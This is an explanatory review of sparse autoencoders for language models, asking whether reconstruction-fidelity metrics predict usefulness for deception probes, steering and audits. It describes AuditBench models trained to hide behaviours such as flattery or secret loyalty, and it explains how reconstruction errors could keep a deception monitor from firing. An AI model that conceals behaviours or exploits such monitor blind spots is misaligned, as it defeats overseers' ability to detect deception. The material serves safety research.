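# When reconstruction fidelity predicts the usefulness of interpretability for safety tasks

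## Sparse autoencoders and the safety tasks they are meant to serve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those states into parts that a person can understand. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Safety researchers took an interest because a model that deceives its users, or pursues an objective its developers never intended, can still write text that looks harmless. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, ends with the hope that a complete list of a model's concepts might one day guarantee that the model will not deceive.

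In practice, researchers have trained and ranked SAEs by a more modest standard, reconstruction fidelity, which is how accurately an SAE reproduces the internal states it receives. It is not obvious how closely this standard relates to catching deception.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer model whose activation vectors had 512 entries. In large models, they have thousands.

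Individual entries are hard to interpret. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a single entry (a "neuron") that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Meaning seems to lie in directions, which are particular mixtures of entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation for the Matterhorn, which would extend far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

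A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model uses many more directions, each nearly at right angles to the rest, and the overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are active on any given token.

The evidence for this picture is good but patchy. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every concept is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, though finding a direction can depend on describing the concept in the right way. When Nanda and colleagues looked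 for the state of the board inside a model trained on the game Othello, simple classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. SAEs rely on the weak version, and if a model represents a concept as something other than a direction, an SAE will split it across several features or miss it.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

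An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a fixed set called its dictionary. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the activation has entries. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent (or a "feature" in many papers).

An encoder takes the activation x and computes a strength for every latent:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights and c a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent with a negative score is simply off. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength, to give the reconstruction x̂:

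x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and b is another learned offset. Training adjusts all the learned numbers so as to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Minimizing the squared distance between x and x̂ encourages fidelity, while minimizing the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty, encourages sparsity. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. The directions must keep a length of 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing x̂ by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

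A small example shows how the loss combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty. Take an activation x = (3, 5) and three latents: A with direction (1, 0), B with (0, 1) and C with (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with offsets of −5, −5 and 0, and b is zero. It computes 3 − 5 = −2 for A, 5 − 5 = 0 for B and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 for C, so only C is active. The decoder returns 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), which has a squared distance of 0.36 from x. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.36 + 0.1 × 5.8 = 0.94.

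If B's offset changes to −4 and C's to −0.8, B fires at 1 and C at 5, and together they give exactly (3, 5). The error is zero and the loss falls to 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so training would move toward this second encoding, which has twice as many active latents. Using C alone would give the lower loss only if λ exceeded 1.8, because the extra latent raises the total strength, which the L1 penalty is based on, only from 5.8 to 6. The loss also doesn't depend on what A, B and C stand for, so it would be the same if C meant "the speaker is lying" and B meant nothing.

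In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The average number of active latents per token, called L0, is the standard measure of sparsity. A low L0 matters because a person can look through a few dozen active latents on a token but not a few million.

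### How fidelity became the target

A proper test of a dictionary would compare its latents with the concepts the model actually uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts. Researchers can build toy data from known concepts and check whether an SAE recovers them, but a language model's activations come without such labels. Researchers can calculate reconstruction error for any activation without labels, human judges, or a list of expected concepts, and training can reduce it directly. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, far more than anyone could label.

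*Towards Monosemanticity* reports that, after spending some time looking for a single metric to guide the work, the team had "yet to find anything satisfactory". A measure borrowed from information theory failed because it could favor SAEs with hundreds of active latents and low error over sparser ones. The team instead used several signals: reading the latents by hand, counting how often latents fire, toy models with known answers, and reconstruction loss.

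Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues relied more on the training loss. It gave them a single number to minimize, so they could plot how it fell as computing power grew and choose the dictionary size and training length accordingly. This approach had some support, since dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, provided λ was reasonable. But the researchers called the loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about" and said they had little confidence that it was the best one.

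Because fidelity and sparsity pull against each other, neither is much use for ranking SAEs without the other. An SAE can nearly always reconstruct better by using more latents. The natural comparison is therefore fidelity at a given L0, and during 2024 a series of new designs competed on it. The main ones are these:

- ReLU: the original design described above, whose L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths (with λ = 1, a latent that should fire at 1 fires at ½).
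- Gated: Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, let one part of the encoder choose which latents fire and another set how strongly, and penalized only the choice.
- TopK: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the k strongest latents on each token, set the rest to zero and dropped the penalty.
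- JumpReLU: Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own learned threshold and penalized the number of active latents instead of their total strength.
- BatchTopK: Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, shared the budget of active latents across a batch, so that some tokens use one latent and others more than eighty.
- Matryoshka: Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation alone, which keeps the early latents general.

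Much of the case for each of the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK designs was a plot of fidelity against L0 on which the new design matched or beat the alternatives. Checks on whether people could understand the latents were smaller and mostly found no clear difference between designs. The BatchTopK paper has no such check, but Bussmann, Leask and Nanda expected its latents to be about as easy to understand as TopK's because the two designs are similar. Matryoshka SAEs are the exception among these designs because they trade a little fidelity for cleaner concepts.

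Gao and colleagues, who did much to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, also described a case where it fails to measure usefulness. An SAE with unlimited latents, exactly one of which fires on each token, could assign every possible activation its own latent. Its reconstruction would be perfect and it would be as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing. Although no real SAE is close to that extreme, the example shows that a better score on these measures does not always mean a better tool.

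### Probes, steering and audits

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept. The usual kind computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, using learned weights, and compares it with a threshold, so in effect it learns one direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites Marks and Tegmark, who trained a linear probe that separated true statements from false ones across a range of topics. A probe can also run on an SAE's latents, often on only the one or few that differ most between positive and negative examples. A successful probe correctly classifies examples it wasn't trained on, including examples of a new kind. A deception monitor, for instance, has to catch a large share of deceptive answers without raising so many false alarms that its operators start to ignore it. Because a probe can also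 read the raw activations directly, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, ask that any probe on SAE latents be compared with a probe on the original activations with the same information.

Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction need not come from an SAE. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an honesty direction by subtracting the activations on dishonest responses from those on honest ones at a single layer, then added it at that layer on every token. With an SAE, the researcher picks a latent and raises or lowers its strength. Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Successful steering produces the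 intended behavior without changing fluency, factual accuracy or unrelated skills. The bridge example meets only the first condition, because the model's description of itself was false. Fidelity may matter less for steering than one would guess, because the researcher can keep the original activation and add only the change in the chosen latent's contribution. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that this preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

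An audit is an investigation of a model that may have a hidden objective or an unexplained behavior. Measuring how well audits work requires models whose hidden behaviors are already known, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent questions the model, with or without an extra tool such as an SAE, and then makes ten guesses about the behavior. The audit succeeds if a separate language model judges one of the guesses correct, and the success rate over 16 runs per model and tool shows what the tool adds. This task is the furthest removed from reconstruction. Even if an SAE reveals the right clue, it doesn't help the audit when the investigator overlooks it, and Sheshadri and colleagues saw agents overlook such clues with several tools.

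None of these definitions of success includes reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, distinguish between recovering a model's concepts, describing them, explaining the model's computations and being useful for a task. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Whether a higher-fidelity SAE improves probes, steering or audits is therefore a separate question for each task. Medicine has long faced the same kind of question about surrogate endpoints, measures such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as strokes.

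If fidelity predicted usefulness, developers could compare SAEs without running the full investigation each time. Sheshadri and colleagues found that running it for every design decision was impractical, and they too used less demanding proxies when developing their tools. But there is already reason to doubt that fidelity is a good proxy. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs and found that gains in fidelity at a given sparsity did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. In the *AuditBench* trials, SAEs gave the investigator little help with any type of model. SAEs can also require a large investment. Gao and colleagues trained a single SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. If fidelity is the wrong guide, effort on that scale goes into tools that score well but do not help, and developers may end up trusting one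 of them to watch for deception.

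## What mean squared error, variance explained and loss recovered measure

Some measures of reconstruction fidelity compare the reconstruction with the original activation as two lists of numbers. For others, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction inside the language model and record how much the model's predictions change. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents SAEs for two of the Qwen3 language models, uses both kinds, with the change in the model's loss as its main measure of fidelity and variance explained as its secondary one. The two kinds can rank the same SAEs differently.

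### Distance between activation and reconstruction

Mean squared error (MSE) is the first term of the SAE training loss, averaged over a large sample of tokens:

MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

Some researchers also divide by the number of entries in the activation. An MSE of 40 could be excellent or terrible depending on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and between models. If every activation were ten times as long, an SAE that did its job equally well would have an MSE a hundred times as large.

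The usual remedy is to divide by the variance of the activations. With x̄ as the average activation, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) are

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

FVE = 1 − FVU

The denominator is the error of a baseline that returns the average activation for every token. This baseline has an FVE of 0, a perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and any reconstruction with a larger error than the baseline has a negative FVE. Some papers call FVE R², and Gao and colleagues call FVU "normalized MSE".

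All of these numbers depend on the size of the error but not on its direction. The small SAE in the previous section turned the activation (3, 5) into (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36. The reconstructions (3.6, 5) and (3, 5.6) have the same squared error. But if a later part of the model, or a probe, uses only the second entry, that entry is exact in (3.6, 5) and off by 0.6 in (3, 5.6).

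*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this observation by showing that two reconstructions can have the same MSE and number of active latents while each preserves some linear readout of the activation better than the other does. An ordinary probe is a linear readout, so two SAEs could have equal fidelity and sparsity while only one preserves the direction that a deception probe uses. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but does not show that they are common among trained SAEs.

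### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Dividing by the variance causes another problem when most of the variance lies along a single direction, as it does in many language models. A few entries of the activation, called massive activations, take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values can stay nearly the same regardless of the text's subject, and they concentrate the model's attention on the tokens where they occur.

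Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how this affects FVE in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested.

The effect on the score follows from a short calculation. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The squared error is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the variance splits in the same way. Therefore

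FVU(total) = w₁ × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(rest)

where FVU(PC1) is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1 and FVU(rest) is the unexplained fraction of everything else. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly: less than 0.3% of the total error in Delisle and Tan's SAEs lay along it. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

FVU(rest) ≈ FVU(total) / (1 − w₁)

The overall FVU therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 1/(1 − w₁), which is 100 when w₁ is 0.99. In that case, an SAE that explains 99.7% of the total variance has an FVU of 0.003 and leaves about 30% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and nothing else would still explain 99% of the total variance.

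Qwen-2.5-7B is more extreme, because PC1 holds 99.888% of its variance, which makes the factor about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The table gives their results for six models, all with TopK SAEs that allow 64 active latents per token. The last column is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

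| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

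As a share of total variance, the Qwen SAEs' error is about 180 times smaller than the Gemma SAEs'. Outside PC1 it is larger, and the Qwen model's loss also increases more. But unexplained variance outside PC1 doesn't rank the models by loss increase either. Pythia-70M has the least unexplained variance outside PC1 but the second-largest loss increase. Models presumably differ in how much a given error affects them, so comparisons between SAEs for different models are unreliable on any of these measures.

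The model relies on the massive activations to direct its attention, so an SAE can't safely drop PC1. But PC1 is easy to reconstruct and dominates the score. Delisle and Tan therefore subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the PC1 part back at the end. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 33% to 22% and the loss increase from 0.115 to 0.065, while total FVE rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%. When they instead rescaled Qwen's activations to make the variance more even across directions, the error outside PC1 fell by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its former value.

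How far this affects published SAEs depends on how their developers handled extreme activations. Delisle and Tan compared FVU outside PC1 with total FVU for several public collections. FVU outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the total in Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times in Qwen Scope. The two were within about 5% of each other in the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. However, OpenAI had rescaled every activation to the same length before training, and the ratio for the same GPT-2 dictionary was 10.9 when measured on the original activations. Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations during training, and the large discrepancy disappeared when Delisle and Tan removed roughly 0.8% of activations from the evaluation. Leaving out only the first token of each text lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but barely changes it in Qwen-2.5-7B. A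 variance-explained figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how extreme activations were handled in training and evaluation.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

The other approach lets the language model continue its computation from x̂ instead of x. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%.

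The plainest measure is the loss increase, the loss with the reconstruction minus the original loss. Many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L(SAE) − L(original)) / (L(baseline) − L(original))

L(baseline) is the loss after a deliberately destructive change at the same place in the model. The standard choice is zero ablation, which replaces the whole activation with zeros. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used zero ablation for their Gated SAEs, and the formula in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark is algebraically the same, though it looks different. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always returns zeros scores 0%.

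Take a model with an original loss of 2.5, a loss of 2.65 with the reconstruction, and a loss of 12 under zero ablation. The SAE has raised the loss by 0.15, out of a possible 9.5:

1 − 0.15/9.5 = 98.4%

A loss of 12 is a very low bar. A model that ignored the text and gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8, so in this example zero ablation leaves the model worse off than if it knew nothing. Now suppose that a gentler baseline, such as replacing each activation with the average one, gives a loss of 5. The same SAE scores

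1 − 0.15/2.5 = 94%

The shortfall has grown from 1.6% to 6%, even though the SAE and the model are unchanged. The high baseline also makes real differences between SAEs look smaller. When zero ablation gives a loss of 12, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.1 scores 98.9%, and one that raises it by 0.3 scores 96.8%. Percentages from papers with different baselines can't be compared without converting them back into losses, which requires both the original loss and the baseline loss.

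Even the raw loss increase omits something, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 50%, "Lyon" 40% and "Rome" 10%, and with the reconstruction it gives "Paris" 50%, "Lyon" 10% and "Rome" 40%. If the next word is "Paris", the loss is the same in both cases. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full set of probabilities:

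KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the original model's probability for token v and q(v) is its probability with the reconstruction in place. In the example, "Paris" contributes nothing, "Lyon" contributes 0.4 × ln(4) and "Rome" contributes 0.1 × ln(¼), for a total of 0.42. KL divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is the better measure of whether the SAE has preserved the model's behavior, but it has no natural scale, and a KL of 0.42 could mean either that the model has confused two cities or that it has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

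Loss recovered can exceed 100%, as it did in *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026). ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the loss of a small Llama model by 0.20, for a loss recovered of 103%, while a standard TopK SAE with the same number of active latents raised it by 0.10. Instead of using one fixed layer, ScopeSAE picks, for each token, the layer whose activation contributes most to the probability of the correct next token, and reconstructs the activation there. Zeng and colleagues argue that the reconstruction removes parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. They also point out that the activation itself depends only on the earlier text. But picking the layer requires knowing the correct next token, so the choice may pass on information that the model would not have in ordinary use. Whatever the cause, a score above 100% cannot mean better than perfect fidelity, because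 a change in loss means that the predictions have changed and the KL divergence is above zero.

Loss increase and KL divergence both measure the effect of replacing the activation with the SAE's output. A monitor that only reads latents doesn't replace the activation, so the model runs normally, and the loss increase is only indirect evidence of how well the SAE has kept the information the model uses. Both measures also depend on the text they are computed on. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, cite a finding by Anders and Bloom that SAEs trained on passages of one length failed to generalize to longer ones.

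### Loss expressed as training compute

Most people can't easily interpret a loss increase of 0.15, and a score of 98.4% can make a reconstruction seem better than it is. Gao and colleagues proposed a more informative measure, the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss against zero ablation, but with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

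The two figures are compatible because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a family of models follows the curve

loss = 1.7 + k × C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute, k is a constant and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The model in the earlier example has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.8 above that floor. The SAE raises it to 2.65, or 0.95 above. The ratio of compute between the two is (0.95/0.8)^(1/0.15), or about 3.1. An SAE that "recovers 98.4%" has therefore left the model performing like one trained with about a third of the compute.

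For a weaker model on the same curve, with a loss of 4.5, an increase of 0.15 corresponds to a factor of only 1.4. A given loss increase undoes more training in a better model. Loss recovered does not reflect this difference because it is linear between the original model's loss and a ruined model's loss.

Compute-equivalent loss requires a scaling curve for the model family, which outsiders can rarely obtain for a commercial model. Two models with equal loss can also be good at different things. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may have lost some abilities completely and kept others intact, while a model trained with a tenth of the compute would probably be somewhat worse at nearly everything. The 10% figure shows that the SAE left out a good deal that GPT-4 uses to predict text, but it doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's concepts.

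### Where the measures part ways

When all these measures move together, the choice between them hardly matters. Gao and colleagues found this among TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents but different dictionary sizes, where MSE had a smooth mathematical relationship with both KL divergence and loss increase. The relationship was weaker across designs. At the same L0 and MSE, TopK SAEs raised the model's loss less than SAEs with other activation functions. The relationship also did not hold when the researchers changed the number of active latents after training, which worsened MSE more than the loss. So MSE can be a better guide to tuning one kind of SAE than to choosing between kinds.

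Comparisons across models are even less reliable. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, describes SAEs with eight active latents per token on the middle layers of two Pythia models. For the model with 70 million parameters, the SAE explained 81% of the variance and its reconstructions raised the loss by 66%. For the model with 410 million, the SAE explained 96% and the loss rose by 76%. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, so an absolute error nearly four times as large was still a smaller fraction of the variance. The study was small, with wide margins of error, and part of the effect came from too little training. With 32 active latents and ten times as much training data, the larger model did slightly better on loss as well. The log also uses its own version of loss recovered, which reaches zero when the loss doubles,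 equivalent to a baseline of 5 for a model with a loss of 2.5.

The underlying reason for such disagreements is that a model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. For a small error, the change in loss is approximately

L(x̂) − L(x) ≈ g · (x̂ − x)

where g is the gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of the activation changes. An error at right angles to g has almost no effect on the loss, however much it adds to the MSE, and a much smaller error along g can do real damage. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) tested this by adding random errors to the outputs of one type of component, the MLP layers, in several language models. The size of the error was only weakly correlated with the change in loss.

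SAE errors aren't random, however, and for a while they looked worse than random. In early 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original, so that the MSE was the same in both cases. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much, as measured by KL divergence. If SAEs made errors exactly where the model was most sensitive, lowering MSE might do little to make them more faithful.

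In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment and got the same result, but argued that the random points were a poor comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A random error spreads evenly over all directions, so much of it falls where the model hardly responds. For a fairer comparison, they made errors by taking the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same pattern of variation, and scaling it to the right length. At layer 6, these errors changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's did, but the match varied considerably between layers.

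*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also suggests that SAE errors in GPT-2 small are probably less abnormal than they first appeared. Pushing an activation toward another real activation had almost the same effect on the model as pushing it toward the SAE's reconstruction of that other activation, apart from a small, systematic shift. Gurnee's experiment still counts against MSE as a measure of fidelity, because errors of the same size had very different effects depending on their direction.

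### Training on the model's output

If the model's predictions are what matter, an obvious response is to train SAEs on them directly. Braun and colleagues did this with what they call end-to-end SAEs. During training, the SAE's output replaces the activation, the language model finishes its computation with its own weights frozen, and the loss compares the result with the original predictions:

loss = KL divergence + φ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

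The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, with φ as its weight. Nothing in the formula asks x̂ to resemble x.

On GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0 (the number of active latents per token). For a loss increase of about 0.145, the end-to-end SAE needed 28 active latents per token, compared with 69 for the ordinary SAE. Braun and colleagues concluded that ordinary SAEs devote part of their capacity to activation patterns that the model makes little use of.

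The end-to-end SAEs did badly by the other standard. The activations in the layers after the SAE were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, even though the final predictions were similar. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents. The later layers seem able to reach the right output in many ways, including some that the original model doesn't use. This would be a serious fault in a tool for safety work, because an investigator reading the latents might get a tidy account of a computation that never happens in the model.

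Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which adds the squared error at all later layers to the loss. It kept most of the gain, using 37 active latents for a loss increase of 0.125, and activations at later layers stayed close to those with an ordinary SAE. Its latents were also consistent across training runs. But end-to-end SAEs took two to three and a half times as long to train as ordinary ones.

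Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of individual latents. End-to-end latents did not change the predictions more than ordinary ones, even though they are chosen for their effect on the output. Those from the version without the extra term changed the predictions least. Lee and Heimersheim compared SAEs at roughly equal L0, which they note may be unfair because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

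Much of the advantage on loss may also come from a simple repair. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on MSE as usual and added KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This reduced the loss increase by 20–50%, about as much as full end-to-end training did. Other light adjustments gave similar gains, and combining them added little, which suggests they all correct the same error. A tiny adapter that could change the SAE in only two directions gave more than half of the benefit.

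A small correction to a dictionary can therefore produce a large gain in loss recovered. Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs reconstructed the model's behavior better, but they did better on some of SAEBench's practical tests and worse on others.

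## Why a low average error can miss the feature that matters

A reconstruction with no error would leave every probe's answer unchanged, and a very small error can change it only a little. A linear probe computes a score w · x, where w is its list of weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, using the reconstruction x̂ shifts that score by at most the length of w times the length of the error:

|w · x − w · x̂| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x − x̂‖

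This holds for every linear probe, including those nobody has trained yet. Nearly perfect fidelity would therefore preserve every linear signal in the activations, but most SAE reconstructions are much less accurate than that.

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.2 on activations with 2,304 entries, as in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and a total variance of 100. Its mean squared error is 20, so a typical error has a length of √20, or about 4.5. If the error spreads evenly over all directions, its typical size along any one of them is √(20/2,304), or about 0.09. If it falls entirely along the direction that a probe reads, and the probe's weights have length 1, the probe's score is off by about 4.5. Suppose also that deceptive answers raise the score by 5 and that an alarm goes off at 2.5. Although the FVU is 0.2 in both cases, the evenly spread error would hardly matter, while the aligned error could cancel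 nearly all of that increase and keep the alarm from going off.

The SAE would have to explain 99.99% of the variance to guarantee a typical error below 0.1 along every direction. Some SAEs score near that level, but mostly where massive activations inflate the total variance. FVU is also an average over tokens, whereas the inequality applies to each token separately, and the tokens that matter for monitoring may have much larger errors than average.

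SAE errors may also be spread unevenly. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied the "dark matter" of SAEs, the part of the activation that SAEs fail to explain, and found that these errors may be pathological and nonlinear (cited in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*).

### Rare features barely affect the average

Deception is presumably rare in most of the text that a monitor reads, and an average hardly registers a rare feature. Suppose a feature adds 5 units along its own direction on one token in 10,000, and an SAE misses it completely. The squared error rises by 25 on those tokens and by 0.0025 on average. With a total variance of 100, FVU goes from 0.2 to 0.200025. In general, missing a feature of size s that fires on a share p of tokens raises FVU by about

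p × s² / total variance

provided that the SAE's other errors don't lie along the same direction.

Retraining the same SAE can change the score far more than missing the rare feature does. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from three random seeds, the numbers that determine an SAE's starting weights. Explained variance had a standard deviation of about 0.001 across seeds, 40 times the drop from missing the rare feature.

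The formula also shows how much a latent can reduce the training loss. Leaving out a feature of size 1 that fires on 1% of tokens adds 0.01 to the mean squared error, four times as much as leaving out the rare feature. If the SAE has only one latent to spare, using it for the common feature lowers the loss more, even if that feature represents a comma and the rare one represents a lie. The rare feature would need a size of 10 instead of 5 to matter equally to the loss.

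### Equal errors, different readouts

In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Aniket Deshpande uses only two tokens and two dimensions to prove that reconstructions with equal error and sparsity can preserve different linear readouts. He uses ridge probes, which minimize squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights, and fits a new probe to each reconstruction instead of reusing the one fitted to the original activations.

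Suppose two tokens have original activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each SAE has a total squared error of 0.25 and uses one latent per token. We then fit a probe with λ = 0.5 to a label that is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. Its prediction for the first token is t²/(t² + 1), where t is the size of that token's nonzero entry. The prediction is 0.50 on the original activations, 0.69 on the first reconstruction and 0.50 on the second. If the labels are swapped, only the second reconstruction changes the prediction for the second token. The average change over all labels is the same for both SAEs, so it would not reveal this difference.

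Deshpande calls any such change "distortion", although in this example the change moves the prediction closer to the correct value of 1. An SAE that shrank the first entry to 0.5 would have the same squared error but would lower the prediction to 0.20.

He also proves a bound in the other direction. If the penalty is fixed and the activations are bounded, a small enough squared error guarantees that the distortion is small for every ridge probe. This bound is the counterpart for refitted probes of the inequality at the start of this section, and it has the same weakness at ordinary levels of fidelity.

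Deshpande then trained SAEs on a loss that adds the average distortion to the squared error. A simpler compressor, which can only keep or drop whole directions, shows why this could help. Dropping a direction with a variance of 100 adds ten times as much squared error as dropping one with a variance of 10. The distortion term, however, levels off once a direction is easy to read. With the penalty set to 1, the distortion terms for dropping these two directions are 0.98 and 0.83, so the combined loss favors the largest directions less than squared error alone does.

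He tested this on GPT-2 small with three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents. The SAEs in each pair started with the same weights and trained on the same data. The new loss reduced distortion by 10.6–11.4% and also lowered reconstruction error very slightly. So SAEs with practically equal fidelity can differ by about a tenth in how well they preserve an average readout. Of a large set of random readouts, 67–69% improved noticeably, but 9–10% got noticeably worse.

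With an SAE trained using the new loss, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text were 1–3% closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, than with the standard SAE. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on sentences where the model has to choose the right one of two names. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents also did slightly worse with the new loss.

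In a synthetic experiment closer to what a safety team would want, Deshpande specified a group of readouts in advance and weighted the distortion term toward them. Distortion on new combinations of those readouts fell by about 25%, with no measurable loss of fidelity. A developer who already knew which directions represent deception could protect them this way, but could also train a probe on them and do without the SAE. The main attraction of an SAE is that it might find signals nobody has specified.

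### Tests with known features

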